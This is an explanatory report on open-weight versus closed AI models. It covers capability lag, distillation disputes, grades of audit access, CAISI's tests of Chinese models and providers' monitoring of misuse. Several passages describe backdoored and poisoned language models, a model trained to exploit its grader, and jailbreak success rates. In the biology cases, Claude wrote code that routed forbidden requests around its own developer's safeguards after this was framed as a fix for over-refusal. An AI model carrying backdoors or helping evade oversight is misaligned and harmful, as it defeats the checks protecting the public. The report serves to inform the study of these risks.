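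The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 on GPQA Diamond. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag on benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this. However, the small models' LM Arena scores were rising faster than those of the best models, at 125 points a year compared with 80.

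Long reasoning takes up memory, which could reduce the size of the model that fits on a local machine. Epoch calculates that 20,000 tokens would take up 15 gibibytes, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. That calculation assumes an older design that stores more data for each token. Qwen3-32B needs only about 5 gigabytes for the same number of tokens.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* covers a larger personal machine, Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro, with 128 gigabytes of memory. The post lists the best open-weight model at five dates that fits on the machine and generates at least 5 tokens a second. These models scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024, then 16, 14, 33 and 47, the last in May 2026. The series includes no closed models, so it shows how much local models improved but not how far they lag behind closed ones.

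The drop from 16 to 14 in March 2025 is a selection error, because the model that scored 16 was still available. The 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation was also available, and it had scored 15 points more than Qwen2.5-32B on an older version of the index. Some of the jump to 33 shown for October 2025 therefore probably happened months earlier.

### How far open-weight models of any size lag

Most other measures compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, regardless of size. Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. For each day, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They then found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better.

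The test is lenient. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. If the test required a higher estimated score, the lag would be six months. Epoch also notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, so the index doesn't include them.

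The leading open-weight models in this period included Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which are far too large for a normal personal computer. But Epoch's data also include Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on a top gaming card if compressed to 4 bits. It scored 144.9 in February 2026. Closed models had reached that level about ten months earlier, around April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3. This lag is a rough estimate from a single model, with a wide margin of error, and the compressed version would probably score a little lower.

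Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are, because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post whose writers run the benchmark WeirdML, compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open-weight models lag by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

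The lag between closed and open-weight models is the time from when a closed model first reaches a given benchmark score to when an open-weight model does. For example, DeepSeek's R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. The lag was shortest around then and has since grown on both public and private tests.

Some of the private results may exaggerate the lag. People who run private benchmarks often use third-party hosts for open-weight models to keep the questions secret, and a host's faulty set-up can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Even so, the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to performance on new tasks. The writers suspect that the gap is even wider in real work, because closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

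Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the trend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The researchers conclude that the time halves with each era.

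The two analyses give different lags for o1-preview because they use different criteria for when a model has caught up. R1 had matched some of o1-preview's scores by January 2025, but its average across the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose was still 12 points lower, and that gap didn't close until May. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they prefer Fable for their own work.

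The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail the most advanced models at hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

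AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks without human help. In one exercise, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The institute gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the defenders and alarms that a real company would have. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

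We can learn little from the AISI comparison about attackers who have only a laptop. V4-Pro is the larger version of V4 Flash, which fits on a top MacBook only when heavily compressed, and GLM-5.2 belongs to a family of models with around 750 billion parameters. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3's weights. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found in a joint preliminary test that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the most recent closed models.

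### The dispute over distilling closed models

Distillation is legal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's forbid training competing models without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese developer that distils Claude therefore breaks a contract and has to hide its identity. People disagree about whether it also commits intellectual-property theft.

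OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo of 12 February 2026, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 23 February, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic made larger claims in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covered the misuse it had stopped since December.

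| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |

Infobae reports that Alibaba's alleged campaign used more than 3,500 accounts and reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Every request included the same instruction, which was designed to make Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Anthropic also claims that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's replies to them as Kimi's. Anthropic counted about 300,000 such requests in ten days and accuses DeepSeek of a similar practice. According to Exame, some of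 the exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies.

The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It says it identified those companies through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching evidence from other companies. In February it traced some of the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. The evidence is detailed enough to take seriously, but outsiders cannot check it.

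The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a model improved. Alibaba's alleged total is about 190 times the 800,000 answers behind the R1 distillations, but s1.1-32B improved a great deal from just 1,000. Anthropic also claims that Alibaba used some of its exchanges with Claude to help design training systems and research model architecture.

In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* reports Moonshot's reply that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Both could be true, because Fable had been out for only about five weeks when K3 appeared, which was too short to influence most of K3's training but long enough for a final round of fine-tuning. Training K3 on 4 billion tokens would take 4,000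 H100s less than half an hour.

Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that China's commerce ministry called the American accusations baseless and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in private talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

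### Detecting and preventing distillation

A single request from a distiller can look like any other customer's, so providers look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to detect large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning. It also looks for accounts that share payment methods or coordinate the timing of their requests. It shares what it finds with other AI companies, cloud providers and governments, and has tightened identity checks on the types of account distillers most often abuse. It is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers.

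Distillers can replace the accounts they lose. Resellers spread distillers' requests over many accounts and mix them with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can stop distillation.

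The defences seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from late November, cites unnamed sources who say the defences have slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. One source adds that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models as teachers instead. Better defences at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have limited effect while other good teachers are available.

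The American government has so far relied mostly on warnings. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose sanctions and to add companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. On 8 September the FBI and two other agencies issued an alert naming six Chinese developers that they said had systematically extracted abilities from American models since 2024.

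A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres above roughly 750 H100s. The rule makes it harder to train a large model, but 750 H100s could train the example model on 800,000 saved answers in about 43 minutes.

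## Who can examine the model itself

Anthropic accuses Alibaba of training Qwen models on Claude's answers. Anyone can download many of the Qwen models and study every weight, but this would not show whether the accusation is true, because weights contain no record of where the training text came from. A copy of the weights is only one kind of access to a model, and what outsiders can find out depends on which kind they have.

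### Four grades of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box" access. The last is access to the developer's data and records. Each row in the table adds to the one above.

| Access | What the examiner has | What the examiner can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers | That a failure exists, by finding a prompt that causes it |
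| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each token | How close the model came to giving a different answer |
| White-box | The weights, and the means to run and retrain them | Which internal calculations lead to an answer, and what the model can do after fine-tuning |
| White-box with records | Training data, code and the developer's own test results | Where a fault came from, and whether the developer knew about it |

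Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, and the first word of its answer determines whether it complies. An examiner who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it comply, while one who also sees the model's probabilities for that first word can read off the 0.1% after one attempt.

White-box access also lets an examiner see the activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer. Qwen3-32B produces 5,120 of them per token at the end of each of its 64 layers. Casper and colleagues give the example of an examiner checking whether a model panders to its users by answering conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, she can compare answers to thousands of prompts and find no difference, but the next prompt might reveal one. With white-box access, she can also train a small program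 to predict the user's politics from the activations. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adjust its answers to them. This is good evidence but not proof, because a better program might have succeeded.

She can also fine-tune the model. Developers often train a model to refuse questions on a dangerous subject without removing its knowledge of that subject. A little further training shows whether the knowledge is still there.

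### How much black-box tests can show

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. No finite number of prompts can prove that a model has no failures. Examiners try only the prompts they think of, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. When a hosted service refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter.

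The weights also make it easier to find failures. An examiner who has them can extend the backward pass used in training to the prompt and find which changes to the prompt would make a bad answer more likely. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by first attacking open models and then trying the same attacks on the closed ones.

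A 2025 experiment at Anthropic supports their argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. One team is a small sample, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data.

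*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks and measure how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage matters most for hosted services, because studying Kimi K3's weights reveals nothing about the filters that a company selling K3 may have added. The two papers are compatible, since this one is about what access is necessary for an audit and the other is about what access is sufficient.

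Developers of closed models worry that examiners with white-box access will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could let auditors run any analysis on its servers without letting them copy the weights, or could bring them to a secure room on its premises. They compare the second arrangement to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors. They concede that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it.

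### What published weights give outsiders

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone white-box access, including people it would never have invited. Anyone can test the model as often as their hardware allows and, unlike with a hosted model, keep their prompts secret from the developer.

A downloaded model file also stays the same. A company can change a hosted model between tests without telling anyone, so a second laboratory that gets a different result may have tested a different model. Two laboratories with downloaded copies can confirm that they have the same version by comparing checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents). They also need the same settings and level of quantisation, because a 4-bit copy doesn't behave exactly like the original.

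For the largest models, this freedom is mostly theoretical. Running Kimi K3 would take three servers with eight H100s each, at about $66 an hour. A university group can study the 32-billion-parameter example on a single GPU.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has used published weights to test Chinese models without their developers' help. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.ai's service. They used the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve it to customers. They first checked their set-up by reproducing the scores Z.ai had published for two of the tests.

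CAISI combines the results of different tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that:

- probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI then looks for an American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one and compares their release dates.

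| Model | Findings published | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more programming and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall, about 6 months older, and to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, about 4 months older |
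| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, far behind the newest American models |
| GLM-5.3 | By October 2026 | About 4 months behind |

The last row comes from Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. Reuters gives the four-month figure for GLM-5.3 in a passage about hacking, where GLM-5.2 was already four months behind, so the figures don't show a steady fall from eight months to four.

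DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old. CAISI attributes the discrepancy to the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. On a partly private set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. Training on the public questions would explain the pattern, but PortBench may also be harder in ways that favour the American models. Outsiders can't check because they can't inspect PortBench.

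CAISI says it chose its tests before it saw the results, but critics still have reason to be wary of a government that evaluates its rivals' products. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's account of a widening gap with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap has stayed fairly constant. Other estimates don't settle the disagreement. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the lag at four months, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says it could be as long as nine.

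The safety comparisons need more care than the ability scores. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models. Nine months later, GLM-5.2 did much better, refusing most openly malicious hacking requests with or without a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser's code, and stated no malicious purpose, it never refused.

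In the GLM-5.2 report's safety tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters on, while the Chinese models ran without filters. A company would also run a downloaded model without filters, so the comparison is fair for someone choosing between the American and Chinese models. It doesn't show which model has the better safety training, and CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the filters off. The public can't get these versions, so CAISI needed the American developers' cooperation, which it didn't need from the Chinese developers.

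Examiners who don't have a model's weights may be unable to test it fully, as happened with Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for any other model. UK AISI planned to run its standard tests on K3 once the weights were released.

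### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

An examiner who has a model's open weights can still miss some of what the model does, because it may behave well on every prompt the examiner tries and badly on one that nobody thought of. Many people argue that open weights make a model transparent, since anyone can get them and they determine everything the model does. Both premises are true if the examiner also has the program that runs the weights, but they don't imply that anyone can find out what the model does.

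The prompt's language alone can greatly change a model's answers. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points if the questions were in Chinese and 7% if they were in English. An examiner who tested it only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws more often when a request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, which has no bearing on how to write the code. The rate rose from 19% for ordinary requests to 27%. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused the difference. It thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage, though the weights alone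 can't show what anyone intended.

A backdoor is a deliberate version of this. Someone trains the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and then to do something else, such as write insecure code. To find the phrase, an examiner needs a clue from inside the model, because there are far too many phrases to try. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 7.6 × 10^25 possible five-token phrases, and a machine that tested a million a second would need over two trillion years to get through them all.

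An examiner may not be able to detect a backdoor in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that someone who trains a model can add a backdoor that no examiner with black-box access could find in any realistic amount of time. This works for any kind of model because the trigger acts like a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An examiner who can read the weights might notice the added part of the model that checks the signature.

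The second result applies even when the examiner has the complete model and its training data. The attacker hides the backdoor in the random numbers chosen at the start of training, and the finished model looks the same as one without a backdoor. The proof covers only some simple types of model, not language models. Draguns and colleagues (2024) later built backdoors in the type of network used for language models, and the standard white-box methods could not trigger them. Nobody has proved that a backdoor in a full-sized language model can be undetectable to someone with the weights, but no known method is sure to find one.

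Someone other than the developer can also plant a backdoor. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to do it. They tested models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the larger models were trained on far more text. For the largest model, the poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the total. In the example model's 36 trillion tokens, the same documents would account for about one token in 86 million. The researchers did not test models trained on that much text, and their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is easier to teach than subtle sabotage.

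The best detection results so far depend on having the weights. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training text, then checks which pieces disturb the model's internal calculations in a way typical of triggers. It found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to the trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner was less reliable when the trigger made the model write insecure code, because the output then varies. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

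A scanner with an 88% success rate is useful against a careless attacker. That rate is a weaker guide to how the scanner would perform against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the backdoor to avoid it. A scan that finds nothing should therefore make a buyer somewhat more confident that a model has no backdoor, but not certain.

In a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The committees also point out that companies adapt and rename downloaded models and build them into other products without disclosing the models' origin. The buyer of such a product may not know which model to test.

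### What weights show about training data

The example model's training text would take up roughly 144 terabytes and its weights take up 64 gigabytes, so the weights can't contain more than a small fraction of the text word for word. Models do memorise some passages, usually ones that appear many times. If an examiner gets a model to reproduce a long passage, that is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but a failed attempt proves very little.

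Reuters reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproducing computer code from memory after testers had told it not to. That code must have been in the model's training data, but Irregular could not have compiled a list of everything else in the data.

Outsiders have to take the developer's word for the rest. In a statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained the base version of its V3 model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It adds that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which the base model may have learned from indirectly. If so, a resemblance between the two companies' models would not prove that DeepSeek had deliberately copied OpenAI's. To test that explanation, a person would need the training data, not just V3's weights, so that they could search it for such pages and count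 them.

Some developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training text of its OLMo models, along with a tool that matches phrases in a model's answer to the training documents that contain them. This gives outsiders the fourth grade of access. They still couldn't rule out a backdoor, because 250 poisoned documents are hard to spot among billions, but an examiner who had found a trigger could search the data for its source.

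### Models inside phones and browsers

Hundreds of millions of people have the weights of Apple's or Google's on-device models on their devices, but almost none of them can examine those weights. Several obstacles keep people who have the file from reading it.

The vendor may have encrypted the file so that only its own software can unlock it. Even without encryption, the file is a long string of bits, and a reader has to know how to divide it up. The same 16 bits could be one 16-bit weight, four 4-bit weights or eight 2-bit weights. The reader also needs the shape of each matrix. An 8,192-by-5,120 matrix has as many entries as a 5,120-by-8,192 one, but multiplying by the wrong one gives nonsense. Finally, the reader has to know the order in which the program uses the matrices and what it does between them. An open-weight developer publishes this information with the weights, while the maker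 of a closed on-device model builds it into its own software.

None of these obstacles is absolute, because the device has to decode the model to run it. In a 2021 study, *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the Android apps they examined that contained machine-learning models didn't protect them at all. They still extracted models from 66% of the apps that did. In 2024, people copied an early version of Gemini Nano out of Chrome and posted it in a form that other programs could run. In practice, then, models are protected by the effort it takes to extract them and by the law.

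Apple ships its model as part of the operating system and lets apps use it through a programming interface that takes prompts and returns answers. In a 2025 technical report, Apple described the model's architecture, the general types of training data, the results of its own tests, and the compression of the on-device model's weights to 2 bits each. It has also licensed a readable copy of the model to registered developers so they can train small sets of extra weights for their apps. This gives them something close to white-box access to one version of the model, without the training data.

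On Android, a system service called AICore holds Gemini Nano and answers requests from apps, which never handle the weights. Google has published less about the current model than Apple has about its own. In 2023, it gave the sizes of the first two versions and said it had distilled them from larger Gemini models. It has since released Gemma 3n, an open-weight model that shares an architecture with a later version of Gemini Nano. Researchers can study Gemma 3n in full to learn how such a model works, but its weights differ from Gemini Nano's, so they can't assume that both models have the same faults.

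A phone's owner has black-box access to the model. She can send it as many prompts as she likes for free, even offline. Apple's and Google's software may filter the prompts and answers, so she may be testing the model and the filters together. She also doesn't control which version she is testing, because Chrome replaces its model in the background and Apple updates its model with the operating system.

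An outside researcher can do the same on many phones and compare the results, or try to extract the model. The filters are also on the device, so outsiders can study them directly, which they can't do with filters on a company's servers. In 2025, a programmer decrypted and published the lists of phrases that Apple's software blocks or removes. American copyright law generally forbids breaking such encryption, with an exception for good-faith security research. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to add an exception for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. A researcher who looks for security holes in an on-device model therefore has firmer legal ground than one who looks for bias.

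A regulator can buy a phone and run any test its owner could. It should record the model and operating system versions, because an update may replace both before anyone can repeat the test. To get a readable copy of the weights, the training data or the vendor's internal test results, it needs the vendor's cooperation or a legal power to demand them.

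## Who can see how the model is used

A regulator who buys a phone can test the model on it but won't learn what other owners ask the model on theirs. That would require access to their prompts and the model's answers. A provider that hosts a model has both, but when a model runs locally, they may exist only on the user's machine.

### What a host can see

A host sees each prompt and answer, which account sent the prompt, when, and from what internet address. It usually also has the account's email address and payment details. Software called a classifier can score each exchange for signs of misuse and block it before the user gets an answer. Staff can then read the flagged exchanges and look for other accounts that share a payment card or an address.

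Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, but over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these profiles talking to at least 25,000 people. A group in Yemen that was designing guided weapons split its work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Because all the sessions ran on Anthropic's service, its staff could connect them.

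A host that finds misuse can refuse requests, close accounts, warn other companies and inform the police. A court may also order it to hand over conversations.

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after replying. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but investigators can't read it later. A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model decides how closely to monitor its customers, and the model's developer doesn't see how they use it.

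### The biology cases

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic was worried enough to investigate further.

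The investigation led to a private platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a zero-data-retention service to hide what the scientists wrote. But its developers had used Claude to help build the platform through other accounts that weren't on that service. In those exchanges, they described their academic customers as sensitive to blocked requests.

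Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

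The other four cases show how much a classifier can miss:

- A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on newer models blocked this work, so the researcher used two older, weaker ones. Anthropic thinks they provided mostly clerical help.
- A customer of a reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The research concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed it because the proposal was about weakening a virus.
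- Two researchers worked on toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. The classifier mostly let them continue, and Anthropic banned them for using Claude from unsupported countries.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in work like this. It wants to know who its users are and keep some record of what they do.

Outsiders can't check these accounts. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. The National (2026) quotes an X user's complaint that nobody can verify what the company says. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic holds the records and has an interest in appearing vigilant. However, Anthropic also reported that the operator quickly returned and that Claude helped evade the company's own safeguards. A company inventing a success story would probably have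 left out those details.

Anthropic presents the cases as real examples of work that could support weapons development. Laboratory tests of a model's abilities can't provide such examples. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* mistakenly applies Anthropic's caveat about those tests to the cases.

### The same work on a local model

If the chikungunya researchers had used an open-weight model on a server in their own institute, the model might have refused to help, but nobody outside would have known. No provider could have flagged the request with a classifier, connected it with others through account records, banned an account, shut down a relay network or shared findings with governments. The researchers also wouldn't have needed false identities or foreign servers, which can attract attention.

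Some evidence would remain outside the model, though none of it would reveal the prompts. The funder would still receive the grant application, and suppliers would still have records of laboratory orders. The website that supplied the weights might have a record of which internet address downloaded them.

The researchers would probably have had a less capable model, which might deter some people. But the bird flu researcher worked for weeks with models that Anthropic considers unable to do expert biology.

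Anthropic found a case in Mali in which a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Anthropic saw the consultant building it and banned the account, but the finished system runs entirely on local models, so the ban had no effect on it and Anthropic can't see which phone numbers it writes dossiers on.

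### Counting private use

Even counting the people who use open-weight models is hard. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that "much of that use is hard to track". Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, also calls adoption inherently hard to measure.

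One source of figures is OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models on many hosts. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of 100 trillion tokens that went through OpenRouter, in which Chinese open models' share rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. eWeek's headline, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, attributes the whole 60% to Chinese models. If both figures describe the same data and Uren is right, the Chinese share is between 30% and 60%.

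OpenRouter can't count what people run on their own machines. Uren quotes the House report's warning that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open-weight models. The missing amount could be large. A gaming card that generates 110 tokens a second for an hour a day produces about 145 million tokens a year. About 690,000 of these cards would generate 100 trillion tokens in a year, as many as the OpenRouter study covered.

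The OpenRouter data probably undercount the use of open-weight models but exaggerate their share of all AI use. People who use only ChatGPT or Claude can go directly to the provider, so they have less reason to use a routing service than people who want to switch between models.

The Takshashila Institution reports more than a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 200,000 models derived from them, but neither number measures how many prompts people sent. Download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. A hospital that downloads a model once and copies it to 500 computers adds one to the total. A company whose test system fetches the same model 50 times a day adds over 18,000 in a year.

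A company can identify a model file on its own computers by its checksum, as DoorDash told the committees it does. But fine-tuning or quantising a model changes the checksum, so a search for known checksums finds only exact copies. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that tracing a model is far harder than locating a piece of equipment once a company has renamed the model and built it into another product.

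The committees learned most about particular companies by asking them. The investigation began with letters sent in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, provided information. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. This is better evidence of how companies use the models than a download count, but three companies can't provide a national total. Asking also wouldn't work for millions of private users.

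### Ways to see local use

There are four main ways to regain some visibility into how people use local models. All except forensic examination work only if the user's software supports them.

| Method | Who would hold the data | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | The maker of the app or operating system | The user runs that software, connects to the internet and leaves reporting on |
| Scanning on the device | The phone maker, security company or employer that runs the scanner | The user can't remove the scanner or use another machine |
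| Marks in text and images | Anyone who receives the output, though reading the mark may take a secret key | The software adds a mark that survives, and somebody shares the output |
| Forensic examination | Police and the courts | Investigators have a suspect, legal authority and a device they can read |

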